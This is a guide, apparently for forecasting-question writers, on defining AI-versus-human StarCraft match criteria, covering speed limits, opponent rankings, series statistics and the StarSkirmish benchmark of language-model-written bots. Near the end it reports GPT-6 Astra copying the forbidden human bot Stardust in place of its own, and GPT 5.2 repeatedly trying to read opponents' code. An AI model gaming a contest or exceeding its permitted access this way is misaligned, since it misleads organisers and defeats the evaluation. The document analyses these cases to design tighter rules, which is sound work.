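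The comparison to speed chess works well for the part of quickness that is thinking. But MaNa's tapping is weak evidence that hands don't limit players, since switching between two hotkeys is much easier than clicking on one wounded soldier in a crowd. Another commenter brought up a fight in which AlphaStar's Stalkers beat an army of Immortals, which normally beat Stalkers. He or she doubted that a robot could have controlled the Stalkers as well if it had to look at a real screen and cycle through control groups. A third commenter pointed out that every click in StarCraft is also a decision, so nobody can measure a player's physical speed separately during a game.

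Korzekwa's reason for wanting a limit doesn't depend on where the human bottleneck is. He argues that people already know computers are fast, so they would learn little from a program that won through speed and more from one that made better decisions. He doesn't think speed alone is enough to beat experts. Very fast, simple bots had existed for years without doing so, and one that reached 19,000 APM lost to Song Byung-gu in 2017.

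In *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions*, Irpan attributes AlphaStar's reliance on execution to the game itself. Programs could surpass humans at chess and Go only by finding better moves. StarCraft also depends on how well moves are executed, so a program can win with "subhuman moves executed well". Irpan thinks no one should be surprised that AlphaStar chose a strategy that worked.

Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents with speed limits above and below the standard one. Lower limits made the agents significantly weaker, but higher limits also reduced their performance. The researchers suggest that the faster agents may have spent their training refining unit control instead of learning varied strategies. These agents mostly played other AlphaStar agents, so the result is better evidence about training than about how much speed helps against a person.

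As with the interface, an author can state the speed limit, or that there is none, without settling this argument. Some comments on Korzekwa's post suggest that a limit could have the more modest purpose of ruling out one explanation for a win, rather than making the match fair. One commenter proposed setting it slightly below what humans can do. A win would then be hard to attribute to speed, and nobody would need to know the exact human figure. However, as with a screen-only rule, a loss would be weaker evidence against the program.

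Another commenter thought a delay of 400 to 500 milliseconds might be enough on its own, because high APM is little use to a player who always reacts late. Such a delay would stop a program from pulling back a soldier at the last moment, but the program could still plan 50 precise orders and have them all arrive half a second later. AlphaStar outfought MaNa in December 2018 despite an average delay of 350 milliseconds. Korzekwa thought human-like interaction needs at least two or three parameters for speed alone.

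### Four ways to write the clause

The rules below become harder to check as they come closer to human conditions:

| Rule | What a replay shows | What else a judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | Nothing to check | Nothing |
| Cap on the average | The average, once the rule names a counting method | Nothing |
| Windowed cap with a delay | Every command and its time, so the cap is easy to check | A record of when the program received each picture or update |
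| Matched hardware and error | Where each order landed | Records of the mouse and keyboard signals, and a test of the human's speed and accuracy |

**Setting no limit** is the right choice for an author who considers quickness part of ability. The question should state that there is no limit, or a resolver may assume a "reasonable" one.

> The program may give any number of commands at any speed. No minimum reaction time applies.

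**A cap on average APM** is easy to check, but it does little to restrict a program in a fight, as the calculation above shows. It mostly guards against bots that act at thousands of APM throughout the game.

> The program's average over each whole game must not exceed 250 APM in real time, as StarCraft II reports it.

**A windowed cap with a delay** is probably the best default for a question about decisions. The organiser should enforce the limits during the game, as DeepMind did, so that nobody has to decide afterwards whether one extra click cancels a win. A judge can then confirm that the cap held by counting commands directly from the replay. An analyser that misplaces events by a few seconds, as Korzekwa's seemed to, could give the wrong count for a window.

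The program may give at most 22 commands in any five seconds of real time, and at most eight in any one second. Each selection and each order counts as one command, including repeats. Camera movements do not count. The organiser's software blocks any command over these limits. It also delays everything the program sees or hears by 250 milliseconds, and publishes a log of both.

The limit of 22 in five seconds comes from AlphaStar's ladder version, but this clause is stricter because it also counts selections and repeats. Twenty-two is near the middle of the 17 to 29 commands that the professionals in Korzekwa's data typically reached in five seconds of combat. An author who wants to stay below the human level could use 17. The other two figures are examples, and the delay would be better based on a reaction test of the human opponent.

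Matching the program's pointer speed and click error to a human's suits the screen-only interface, where the program already sends mouse and keyboard signals. A device between the program and the game can limit how fast the pointer moves and shift each click by a small random distance. The organiser has to measure the human's speed and accuracy first, and a person may click more accurately in a quiet test than in the middle of a battle.

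The program controls the game through a device that imitates one mouse and one keyboard. Before the match, the human opponent takes a published test of pointing speed and accuracy. The device limits the program's pointer to the human's median speed for each distance and target size, and adds random errors with the same average size as the human's. The device does not repeat a key that the program holds down. The organiser publishes the test results and all signals from the device.

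## Whom the AI must beat, and over how many games

TLO, AlphaStar's first professional opponent, meets only some definitions of a top player. DeepMind introduced him as a top professional Zerg player who was also at Grandmaster level as Protoss, the race he played against AlphaStar. He had practised about a hundred Protoss games for the match and, as Synced (2019) reported, rated his Protoss "not pro level", though probably in the top percentile of players. Someone resolving the question "Has an AI beaten a professional?" could answer yes because TLO was a professional, or no because he rated his Protoss below that level.

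### Four ways to define a top player

A question can require the AI to beat **a named player**, such as Serral (Joona Sotala, a Finnish Zerg player who won the 2018 world championship). This leaves no doubt about the opponent, but it excludes everyone else, including anyone who has become stronger than him. He may also retire, refuse to play or be past his best when the match takes place, so this definition suits a question that stays open for a few months.

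The criterion can require an opponent who holds a stated place in a stated ranking on a stated date. "One of the top ten players" allows any opponent who is in form, and it still works if one player retires. It may exclude a strong player who enters few tournaments. The criterion also has to specify whether one ranking covers all three races. DeepMind described MaNa as "among the 10 strongest Protoss players", without naming a ranking. That can be true even though he apparently finished 13th on the 2018 circuit, which covered all three races.

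Requiring **a recent title** admits a champion whose form has since collapsed and excludes a player who keeps finishing second. The question should name the tournament, because the most prestigious event changes. Serral won the World Championship Series in 2018, IEM Katowice in 2022 and 2024, and the Esports World Cup in 2025.

A **ladder percentile** usually applies to the AI's own rating, so the AI doesn't have to beat anyone in particular. A program could meet it by beating most good players, even if it would lose to every champion. The standard also changes with the ranked population. In 2019 about 90,000 people had a ranking on the European ladder, so "above 99.8%" meant roughly the top 180. Grandmaster, which Korzekwa describes as the top 200 players in each region, was nearly the same standard. If half the ranked players left, all of them beginners, "above 99.8%" would mean the top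 90, while Grandmaster would still be the same 200 people. If players left evenly at every level, the percentile would stay about as hard to reach, and Grandmaster would become easier.

Each of the first three definitions also needs a rule about race. TLO played AlphaStar with his second-best race and said afterwards that he hoped for a rematch with his strongest. Unless the question requires the human to play their usual race, the AI could beat a world champion who plays Protoss only as well as a good amateur.

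### AlphaStar against TLO and MaNa

AlphaStar beat TLO 5–0 on 12 December 2018 and MaNa 5–0 a week later. All ten games were Protoss against Protoss on one map, and AlphaStar's actions were less restricted than in 2019. MaNa plays Protoss professionally, so his match is much better evidence of how AlphaStar compared with professionals than TLO's is.

MaNa then won the live game on 24 January 2019 against the half-trained prototype that had to move a camera. Korzekwa writes that MaNa won by exploiting a "blatant failure" in how the program managed its units. He suspects that the camera and the short training mattered most, but he finds it hard to dismiss a third explanation, that the December agents had similar flaws and MaNa needed a few games to learn to exploit them.

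The evidence for short training is fairly good. The prototype had trained for about as long as the agents that played TLO, which had lost 94% of their training games against the agents that later beat MaNa. But those games were between programs, so they are weak evidence of how the stronger agents would have coped with MaNa's raids.

### AlphaStar on the ladder

In 2019 AlphaStar played on the European ladder under anonymous accounts, against people who had agreed that they might meet it. Vinyals and colleagues tested three versions. The first had only learned to imitate humans and ranked above 84% of players. The second, after 27 days of further training, reached the top 0.5%. The final version, after 44 days, played 30 games with each race:

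| Race | Wins in 30 games | Rating | Expected win rate against TLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 | 6,275 | 46% |
| Terran | 18 | 6,048 | 31% |
| Zerg | 18 | 5,835 | 19% |

The last column comes from a formula in the same paper. A player rated *r* beats one rated *s* with a probability of approximately Φ((*r* − *s*) / 568), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. TLO's rating, averaged over his 200 most recent games, was 6,336, so the final AlphaStar would have been a slight underdog against him as Protoss and a clear one with the other two races. An earlier version had beaten him 5–0 in December, but he was playing his weaker race and the program had fewer restrictions. Before the paper came out, Korzekwa had guessed that AlphaStar's ladder rating would not make it the favourite in a rematch.

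The ratings are rough because, under the same formula, 30 games against similar opponents fix a rating only to within about 250 points either way. AlphaStar's true chance as Protoss against TLO could have been between about 30% and over 60%. DeepMind had also spread the final version's games over several accounts, so it estimated the ratings from the results with Blizzard's formula instead of taking them from the ladder. It checked the method on TLO's games and got 6,334, almost exactly his official rating. A question that requires "a rating shown on the official ladder" would still exclude AlphaStar's published ratings.

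The *Nature* paper ranks AlphaStar above 99.8% of people who had played enough in recent months to have a rank on the European server. DeepMind's announcement leaves out the region and gives the figure as "99.8% of active players on Battle.net". A chart caption in the paper puts the final version within the top 0.15% on average, so it would pass a threshold of 99.8% but not one of 99.9%.

The Scientific American headline *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* is broader still. According to the article, AlphaStar won 61 of its 90 games and often played professionals, but "wasn't able to beat the best player in the world". Jon Dodge, an AI researcher, calls AlphaStar essentially superhuman in the same article, while Churchill, who had seen the same results, thinks it "not yet even close" to world-champion level. DeepMind considered its benchmark met and said it had completed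 the StarCraft II challenge.

### The games against Serral

A few days later, at Blizzard's convention BlizzCon, AlphaStar seems to have beaten a much stronger player. In the forum thread *AlphaStar reaches GM in all three races* (2019), one poster linked to tweets by TLO and reported that AlphaStar had beaten Serral 4–1, with both playing Zerg. Another added that Serral couldn't use his own equipment or set up his hotkeys, the key assignments professionals rely on to control several groups of units. A third disputed the races and thought Serral was playing either as Protoss or against it.

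This is second-hand evidence of an informal event. The thread doesn't specify the patch, the maps or any limit on AlphaStar's speed. An earlier post in the thread reports, in as little detail, that Serral won when AlphaStar played Terran. If the 4–1 result is right, it is AlphaStar's best result judged by the strength of the opponent, but unfamiliar keys are a serious handicap in a game where professionals give several commands a second.

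The table shows which definitions each result would meet:

| Definition | TLO, 5–0 | MaNa, 5–0 | Ladder, 2019 | Serral, 4–1 as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any professional | Yes, unless he must play his usual race | Yes | Unclear, because the total mixes professionals with others | Yes |
| Top 10 in a ranking | No | No overall, but yes among Protoss players according to DeepMind | No | Almost certainly |
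| World title in the past two years | No | No | No | Yes |
| AI rated above 99.8% of ranked players in a region | Not tested | Not tested | Yes | Not tested |

The best-documented results meet only the weaker definitions. The only result that meets the stronger ones is documented in forum posts, and it came two weeks too early to count for the Metaculus question about top-10 players.

### What a short series can prove

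If AlphaStar and MaNa had been equally strong, AlphaStar would still have won all five games about 3% of the time (0.5<sup>5</sup> = 0.031). The usual 95% confidence interval for its win rate after a 5–0 result runs from 48% to 100%, where 48% is the win rate at which five straight wins would happen 2.5% of the time. By this standard, even a perfect score in five games doesn't quite show that AlphaStar would have won more than half its games against him. A one-sided 95% test does show it, with a lower bound of 55%. For 4–1, the reported score against Serral, the lower end of the usual interval is only 28%, and an evenly matched player would do at least that well 19% of the time.

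These calculations assume a constant win rate. In December 2018 MaNa faced a different agent in each game, so his 5–0 loss is closer to five single games against five related programs.

A best-of-five that ends when one side has three wins is weaker evidence than a 5–0. Suppose the AI wins 40% of single games. It can take the series 3–0, 3–1 or 3–2, and the chances add up as follows:

0.4³ + 3 × 0.4³ × 0.6 + 6 × 0.4³ × 0.6² = 0.064 + 0.115 + 0.138 = 0.317

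The weaker side therefore wins about 32% of such series. A best-of-nine only lowers this to 27%.

Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If a program with a 40% win rate plays a best-of-five against each of five top players, it has an 85% chance of winning at least one series. The question "Will an AI beat any top-10 player in a best-of-five by 2030?" could therefore easily resolve yes for a program weaker than every player it meets. The same can happen if a laboratory plays in private and publishes only its wins. DeepMind kept its December matches secret for over a month. Nothing suggests that it hid any losses, but outsiders couldn't have known if it had.

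To show that the AI is really the stronger player takes many more games. A common standard is that an even player should pass the test at most 5% of the time, while a player with a true win rate of *p* should pass 80% of the time. The number of games is then approximately

*n* = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]²

For *p* = 0.6, this gives roughly 150 games. It takes about 37 games for a win rate of 70%, 15 for 80%, and over 600 for 55%. DeepMind used samples of this size when it could. To check whether test agents with particular strategies could beat its main agents, Vinyals and colleagues counted how often a test agent won more than 80 of 160 games.

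The next table shows how often an AI would meet each of several rules that a question might use, given its true chance of winning a single game.

| Rule | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win one game | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Win a best-of-five | 32% | 50% | 68% | 84% | 94% |
| Win a best-of-nine | 27% | 50% | 73% | 90% | 98% |
| Win 5–0 | 1% | 3% | 8% | 17% | 33% |
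| Win 15 of 20 | under 1% | 2% | 13% | 42% | 80% |
| Win 26 of 40 | under 1% | 4% | 32% | 81% | 99% |
| Win 86 of 150 | under 1% | 4% | 77% | over 99% | over 99% |

Weak programs rarely pass a 5–0 rule, but most strong ones fail it too. Even an AI that wins 80% of its games would fail two times out of three. Requiring 26 wins in 40 games is a reasonable compromise for a prepared match. At about ten minutes a game, 40 games take roughly seven hours, compared with 25 hours for 150 games.

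*Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (Volz and Naujoks, 2020) classes matches against professionals as "milestone challenges", each of which poses one specific problem under fixed constraints, whereas a benchmark is a set of tests for different abilities. Volz and Naujoks admire the wins but think they produce few results that researchers can interpret, partly because the programs are too expensive to test extensively. They want benchmarks to include enough runs for robust statistics. Question writers could require the same of matches, but they don't have to, because "The AI wins a best-of-five against the champion" is a clear event that people may want to forecast for its own sake. It would be a mistake, though, to read the result as a measurement of who is stronger.

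### Ladder games and prepared matches

On a ladder, the AI plays many opponents, which partly solves the sample-size problem. Ladder results don't show how well the AI would do against one good player who has studied it.

Anonymity is the main reason. Vinyals and colleagues hid AlphaStar's identity to keep conditions stable, and they acknowledge that their test doesn't directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar "under repeated play". Someone who meets an unknown account once has no reason to look for a machine's weaknesses and little time to use any they find. Anonymity is also hard to maintain. Scientific American reports that players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. This happened 50 games into the test of the second version, and DeepMind then began switching accounts regularly.

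Some players did find weaknesses once they could watch replays. Korzekwa describes games in which the suspected AlphaStar accounts trapped their own units behind buildings, crowded an army into a dangerous bottleneck, or kept to a failing plan. The Dutch streamer Lowko noticed odd behaviour towards the end of a game he won, and found much more of it in the replay. A player who knew these habits beforehand could have planned for them.

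DeepMind had tried to remove such weaknesses through training. Its league included *exploiters*, programs trained only to find flaws in the main agents. The exploiters became less successful over time, which Vinyals and colleagues take as a sign that the main agents had become more robust. This is reasonable evidence of robustness against opponents that learn as AlphaStar does, but people may look for different flaws. Churchill told Scientific American that AlphaStar remained vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen.

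The December 2018 matches were also a poor test of whether humans could exploit the AI's weaknesses, although the players knew they were facing an AI. DeepMind drew a different agent from its league for each game, and each agent had its own style. COGconnected's *A Well-Trained AI Took on StarCraft II Pros* reports that TLO had watched footage of AlphaStar and was "extremely confident" beforehand, but couldn't read an opponent that kept changing strategy. MaNa said after his losses that he had realised how much his play depends on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions.

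A prepared match should let the human practise against the same program that will play the match. Human professionals also vary their strategies to avoid being predictable, which is one possible defence of the changing agents, but their opponents can study years of their games. AlphaStar's 2019 version learned from 971,000 human games, while its opponents had almost none of its games to study.

A ladder win rate is also hard to use as a threshold. Matchmaking favors opponents with similar ratings, so even a very strong player whose rating has settled may win only a little over half the time. DeepMind started the final version's accounts at ratings based on the weaker second version, which probably helps explain why it won 68% of its games. A ladder question should therefore specify a rating or percentile and a minimum number of games, rather than a win rate.

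### A headline without its handicap

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, won a three-game series against KataGo, which many consider the strongest Go program. The headline of the International Business Times article *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* compares the series with Lee Sedol's loss to AlphaGo ten years earlier. Someone who read only the headline could conclude that humans had caught up with machines at Go.

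According to the article, Shin had a two-stone handicap, meaning that he started with two stones on the board as the weaker side, whereas Lee had played on even terms. An AI-based estimate gave Shin a 99% chance of winning the deciding game before it began, equivalent to a lead of about 18.5 points. He still lost one of the three games. Before the series, he had said that it was "currently impossible" to beat AI in an even game.

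The time limits also differed. Shin had five hours and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds for each move. The organisers were open about these conditions, but a question that asked only whether the top human would beat the top Go program in 2026 would have resolved yes, even though Shin thought he had no chance in an even game.

StarCraft has less obvious equivalents of the two stones. Serral played with unfamiliar hotkeys at BlizzCon and TLO played his second-best race, both of which helped the AI. A forum post or headline that gives only "4–1" or "5–0" omits these handicaps, so the criteria should list the conditions that would disqualify a result.

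### Sample clauses

For the opponent, a ranking is usually the best choice if the question will be open for more than a few months:

> The opponent is in the top ten of [ranking], across all races, on the day before the organiser announces the match. They play the race they used in most of their tournament games over the previous 12 months, with their own mouse, keyboard and hotkeys. Neither side receives extra units, resources or time.

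An author who wants a higher standard can replace the first sentence:

> The opponent won [tournament] in one of its last two editions before the match.

The format should prevent a laboratory from choosing its best result afterwards and give the human a fair chance to prepare:

> The organiser announces the opponent, the dates and the number of games at least 30 days before the first game. Only the first match that meets all these conditions counts. The opponent may play up to 100 practice games against the program and keep the replays. The same program plays every practice and match game.

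AlphaStar's wins in December 2018 would fail this clause, because DeepMind had not announced the matches and used a new agent in each game. The human player also needs a reason to prepare seriously. Shin received 50 million won for each game and another 50 million for each win, and a StarCraft organiser could pay a similar bonus.

The threshold depends on whether the author wants to forecast an event or measure strength:

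> **Event:** The program wins a best-of-seven.

> **Strength:** The players complete 40 games, with at most eight on any one day. The program wins at least 26.

A program that wins 60% of its games would win the best-of-seven 71% of the time but pass the 40-game test only 32% of the time. Forecasters should therefore give quite different answers to the two versions.

For a ladder question, the rule concerns the program's own rating:

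> The program plays at least 150 ranked one-on-one games with one race on one region's official ladder, under one account that does not identify it. After the last game, its displayed Battle.net rating is higher than that of 99.8% of ranked players in the region. If somebody publicly identifies the account before the 150th game, the attempt does not count.

With 150 games, the rating is uncertain by about 115 points either way, less than half the uncertainty for each of AlphaStar's races.

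## What counts as the AI

Samsung's bot SAIDA won the 2018 AIIDE competition with strategies its developers coded by hand. MIT Technology Review reported that it chose its plan based on the opponent's actions and finished ahead of two bots that used machine learning, one from Facebook and one from a group in China. Most people would call SAIDA an AI, but someone tracking the pace of progress in machine learning would learn little from its victory, except that learned bots were still losing to hand-coded ones. A question about whether "an AI" will beat a champion covers both SAIDA and programs that have almost nothing in common with it.

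### Four kinds of program

In a hand-written program, people work out the strategy and the computer carries it out quickly. If such a program beat a champion, it would show that programmers had put enough knowledge of StarCraft into rules. This would be weak evidence about AI in general, because another game would need another set of rules.

A neural network trained on human replays, as AlphaStar was at first, learns its strategy from examples. A win by such a network is evidence about a training method that laboratories can try on other problems if they have enough examples and computing power. Some of the credit belongs to the players in the replays, so an author who wants to exclude their contribution could require a program that learned only from its own games.

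A language model can also choose the moves during play, as in the experiments by Ma and colleagues. If a general-purpose model beat a champion this way with little help from scripts, the win would suggest that broad knowledge and reasoning carry over to a fast game the model was not built for.

Finally, a language model can write a program beforehand and take no part in the game. *A New Approach to Solving SMAC Task* (2024) does this for small combat scenarios with a method called *LLM-SMAC*. The model reads a task description and writes a decision tree, a set of if-then rules, to control the units. The finished program may look much like SAIDA. If it won, that would show that the model can program and learn from test games, but not that it can respond to a surprise during a game.

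Many systems combine several methods. One of Tencent's 2018 agents had a controller that oversaw several algorithms for lower-level tasks, according to The Next Web's *Tencent created AI agents that can beat StarCraft 2's Cheater AI* (2018). *From Code to Play*, by Eberhardinger, Goodman and colleagues, describes a benchmark in which language models write and alter game-playing programs within a hill-climbing search, which keeps a change only if it doesn't make the program worse. Labels such as "learned" or "written by AI" don't fit these cases well, so criteria are easier to apply if they specify who or what makes particular decisions, such as what to build and when to attack.

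### How StarSkirmish works

StarSkirmish, a benchmark by the developer Kai McPheeters, tests how well language models write bots. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), each model has one hour to write a Protoss bot in C++ for Brood War, using BWAPI. The bot then plays other Protoss bots on three two-player maps: Heartbreak Ridge, Benzene and Destination. If a game reaches 60 minutes, the side that has destroyed more units and buildings wins.

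Each model starts with a skeleton bot that can only mine, the source code of three simple demo bots, and two standard libraries, one for simulating combat and one for analysing maps. It can compile its bot, play practice games against opponents of different strengths and read a summary of each game. When the hour ends, whatever is in its folder becomes the final bot.

In version 0.2, published on 15 October 2026, nine models each wrote five bots, and each bot played 18 games against every opponent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, but its bots won only 7% of their games (about 19 of 270) against the three strongest human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. A program with a 7% chance of winning each game would win a best-of-five match about three times in a thousand.

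One hour is very little compared with the years people have spent on the strongest bots, and McPheeters acknowledges that the limit is a factor. But he points out that real bot tournaments are significantly harder than playing on three two-player maps.

The overall score can make the models look stronger than this because it counts all 13 opponents, including the three demo bots whose code every model could read. A bot that beat those three every time and lost every other game would still score 23 out of 100.

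### Why the two versions' scores don't compare

Version 0.1 came out less than three weeks earlier, on 26 September. The task was the same, but *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) describes a different way of running and scoring it. A *harness* is the software that gives a model its tools and returns the results to it.

| | Version 0.1 | Version 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The same third-party harness for every model | Each laboratory's own coding tool |
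| Reasoning effort | "High" | "Max", except "high" for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which goes no further |
| Opponents | 9 human-written bots, 3 demo bots and the other models' bots | 10 human-written bots and 3 demo bots |
| Games per pair | 6 | 18 |
| Score | Based on Elo ratings, with the weakest demo bot at 0 and Stardust at 100 | Percentage of games won |

Elo is a rating system from chess in which a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. For version 0.1, McPheeters fitted the ratings to all the games at once, and 49 of each model-written bot's 61 opponents were other model-written bots. He then calculated how often a bot with a given rating should beat the human-written and demo bots, and rescaled the result.

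Life.ru's *ИИ поймали на читерстве на турнире по StarCraft* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 50 on version 0.1. On version 0.2 the model scored between 37 and 39. Putting both scores on one chart would make it look as if the model had become worse at StarCraft.

The scale alone can produce much of this drop. Suppose, using invented figures, that Stardust would win 90% of its games against the old reference bots and the weakest demo bot would win 4%. A bot that scores 50 on version 0.1 is halfway between them, so it wins 47% of its games. Version 0.2 seems to have added PurpleWave to the opponents. If the same bot lost every game to PurpleWave, its win rate over 13 opponents would be 43%, and its score would have fallen by seven points with no change to its code.

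Astra and Opus were practically tied on version 0.1, but Astra was clearly ahead on version 0.2. The change could come from the higher effort, the new opponents or the harness, since Astra now ran in OpenAI's Codex and Opus in Anthropic's Claude Code. Version 0.2 therefore compares combinations of model and harness, and a question about it should name both.

It is also unclear how much either version measures beyond this one task. In September McPheeters reported strong correlations with four public coding benchmarks. In October he found that the scores correlated only weakly with a widely used index of general model quality (a rank correlation of 0.26) and less strongly than before with one of the coding benchmarks. He suggests that laboratories may be tuning their models for the most popular tests. This is possible, but with nine models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 before chance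 becomes an unlikely explanation, and he had changed both the models and the harness since September.

### Bots against bots

No human plays in StarSkirmish. "Human-written" means that people wrote the opposing bots. A win over Stardust would not be direct evidence of how Astra's bot would do against a professional such as Song Byung-gu, who easily beat the bots of 2017.

Press reports have been unclear about this. The headline of MeinMMO's *ChatGPT konnte einen Menschen bei StarCraft nicht schlagen* is about ChatGPT failing to beat a human, but the article describes a contest with a human-developed bot. La Nación's *Pusieron a un bot de GPT-6 Astra a jugar al StarCraft* (2026) reports that no AI has yet beaten a human's bot at Brood War. Astra occasionally beats the best of these bots, so the claim is true only if "beat" means winning more often than losing and "a human's bot" means one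 of the strongest.

The "human-written" label may also become less reliable if Steamhammer's developer is right about his rivals' use of AI. A question about whether a model's bot will beat "the best human-written bot" should therefore name the opposing bot and its version.

### The Stardust incident

McPheeters also runs a longer contest, StarSkirmish Hillclimb, in which Astra and Opus keep improving their bots as they advance through five tiers of opponents. Playtech's *GPT-6 Astra nu a reușit să bată oamenii la StarCraft* reports that Hillclimb doesn't have the benchmark's one-hour limit, although several news reports apply that limit to it.

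On 2 October 2026, while struggling against the human-written bots, Astra downloaded a copy of Stardust and used it in place of its own bot. Kotzer (2026) reported this for the games site Kotaku in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat*. McPheeters announced that he was rolling back Astra's code so that it would not be "contaminated", and he let Astra continue. A few hours later he said that Astra could now beat top-tier bots.

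Its next opponent was Pluto, a human-written bot that McPheeters called the best in the world. Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) reports that on 4 October he asked on social media whether Astra could avoid going "0 — 1000", and answered two hours later that it could not. He apparently meant games against Pluto. If Astra's bot did lose 1,000 games in a row, its chance of winning a single game was probably below 0.3%.

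Accounts of the rules differ. Bauer, in *GPT-6 Astra schummelt bei StarCraft-Experiment und kopiert einfach einen bestehenden Bot*, writes that the models could practise against established bots but that the rules expressly forbade them to read those bots' source code. *Модель GPT-6 Astra скачала чужого бота во время турнира StarCraft* (2026) says only that Astra used a resource the rules had not provided for. Bauer's version is probably right, because it is more specific and fits McPheeters' own description of the episode as cheating, but it is still second-hand.

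McPheeters and Kotaku both wrote that Astra "got frustrated". The Russian article objects that the reports describe a sequence of events and don't establish that the model had emotions or meant to break the rules. A resolver doesn't need to settle this if the criteria disqualify any program that contains somebody else's bot, whatever the reason. A clause against "cheating" would invite an argument about intent.

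Under Stardust's licence, people may use the code freely, but they need written consent from its developer, bmnielsen, to submit forks (modified copies) to StarCraft AI competitions. He added this condition because minimally altered copies of his earlier bot, Locutus, had flooded tournaments in 2018. Someone could argue that an unmodified copy is not a fork, or that a streamed experiment is not a competition, though either reading would defeat the purpose of the condition. Other bots have looser licences, so a forecasting question needs its own rule.

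The copy would have been useful because Stardust won 1,291 of its 1,350 games at the 2021 AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition. If Astra had used the copy to beat a Tier A bot, the question "Will a bot entered by GPT-6 Astra beat a Tier A bot?" would have resolved yes, but it would have resolved no if it had said "written by" instead of "entered by".

The rollback removed Stardust from Astra's code, but it's unclear from the reports whether McPheeters also erased what Astra had read from its working memory. If he didn't, Astra's later version could contain ideas from Stardust, even if every line was new. There is no evidence that this happened, but a question about the later wins would need a rule for that case.

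### Borrowed code and outside help

The criteria should allow some borrowed code. StarSkirmish gives every model the map library BWEM and the combat simulator FAP, and Stardust uses BWEM and a modified FAP. AIIDE offers newcomers a complete bot, UAlbertaBot, to modify. The Chinese group that came third there in 2018 built its bot in six weeks by adapting existing code.

Disclosure is a workable alternative. The organizers of a StarCraft contest at GIST, a South Korean university, ask entrants on the entry form to list every other bot or project from which they took code, logic or techniques. Others can check such a list if the source code is published. Whoever writes a question about authorship can then allow named libraries and exclude all other borrowed work.

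Cutting off internet access, as StarSkirmish 0.2 does for its models, makes copying harder. Local files can pose a similar problem. In a post on HN Showcase, the developer of LLM Skirmish, an earlier contest between model-written strategies, estimates that a third of the code went into securing the test environment, because OpenAI's GPT 5.2 kept trying to read its opponents' strategies in advance. Even in a secure environment, a model could reproduce parts of Stardust from memory, since the source code has been public for years and the model might have seen it in training. The finished code therefore needs checking as well.

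People can also help in less obvious ways, such as choosing the libraries, writing the summaries of practice games and putting advice into the prompt. McPheeters' rollback was a human decision about which version of the bot should continue. Help that every entrant receives before the start does little harm if the organiser publishes it. Help during the attempt is harder to judge, because one good hint after a lost game may be worth more than an hour of the model's own work.

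### Freezing, number of entries and computing limits

If a program can change during a match, it is unclear what won, so it seems reasonable to freeze the code but let the program save what it learns between games. Humans also learn between games, and a complete freeze would be stricter than normal practice. AIIDE lets bots save files after one game and read them before another, so a bot can learn which openings work against an opponent. GIST asks entrants whether their bot does this. The version of a language model that plays live should also be fixed, because its developer may update it at any time.

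The number of attempts matters because the same model can write bots of very different strength. Gemini 4 Argon's best and worst runs on version 0.2 were 18 points apart, compared with nine for Astra and eight for Opus. If Google could run the test five times and enter only the best bot, its score might be about nine points higher than the average that McPheeters reports. AIIDE allows one entry per author or institution, but for language models the rule should also limit the number of attempts behind that entry.

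Computing limits apply at two stages. While a model is writing, a time limit doesn't fix how much computing it uses. GPT-6.1 Sol and Astra both had one hour on version 0.2, but Sol came second at just over a tenth of Astra's cost per run. In version 0.1, a model could also delegate research to subagents, which are additional instances of a model. An author who wants to know what a model can do cheaply should set the limit in dollars instead of hours.

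During the game, the program's computing time is limited. Brood War runs at about 24 frames per second, which leaves roughly 42 milliseconds per frame. At AIIDE in 2021, BananaBrain exceeded the organisers' time limit in 97 of its 1,350 games. The AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition's *Registration Instructions* also ask whether an entry needs a graphics processor, which a large neural network usually would.

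### Sample clauses

The author should first choose one definition of the AI:

Any computer program that chooses its own commands during the game counts as the AI, even if people wrote its rules by hand.

A neural network trained on StarCraft games must decide what to build, where to send units and when to attack. Hand-written code may only turn these decisions into commands.

> **Language model playing live** means that a language model makes these decisions during the game. Its developer also offers the model for general use, and the model has had no extra training on StarCraft.

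> **Program by a language model:** A language model wrote all the code that makes these decisions, apart from the libraries listed below. The model's developer also offers it for general use, and the model takes no part in the game.

SAIDA would meet only the broadest of these definitions. AlphaStar would also count as a trained network. The bots that models write for StarSkirmish would meet the last definition if the list included the libraries and starting code that the models receive.

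The remaining clauses are for a program by a language model:

> The program's code may include BWAPI, BWEM, FAP and any starting code that the organiser published before the attempt. The rest contains no run of 20 consecutive lines that also appears in another StarCraft bot. The developers publish the full source code within seven days of the last game.

> During the attempt, the model can reach only the organiser's test computer. It may play practice games but may not read other bots' code. Nobody may give it advice or edit its files. If anyone breaks this rule, the attempt ends, and restoring an earlier version does not allow it to continue.

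> The organiser **freezes** the program by collecting it before the first game and publishing a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters a file. The program may save and read its own notes between games. Nobody, including the model, may change the program's code.

> The developer registers the attempt before it starts and enters the program that the attempt produces. The model and any subagents may use at most $1,000 of computing at public prices. During games, the program runs on one desktop computer and loses any game in which it takes more than 42 milliseconds on more than 300 frames.

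The 20-line test is easy to apply but easy to evade, since a model could rename the variables in a copied passage. A stricter author could name a plagiarism checker and set a maximum score. The dollar and frame limits are only examples. Under these clauses, Astra's attempt would have ended on 2 October, and its later wins would have counted only as part of a new, registered attempt.

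## Writing the question and resolving it

A question can have a clause for every field in the earlier sections and still be a bad one. The answer may tell nobody anything they wanted to know, the evidence may be something no organiser would publish, or the match may never take place. Working in a sensible order helps with the first two problems, but the third needs its own rule.

### From purpose to text

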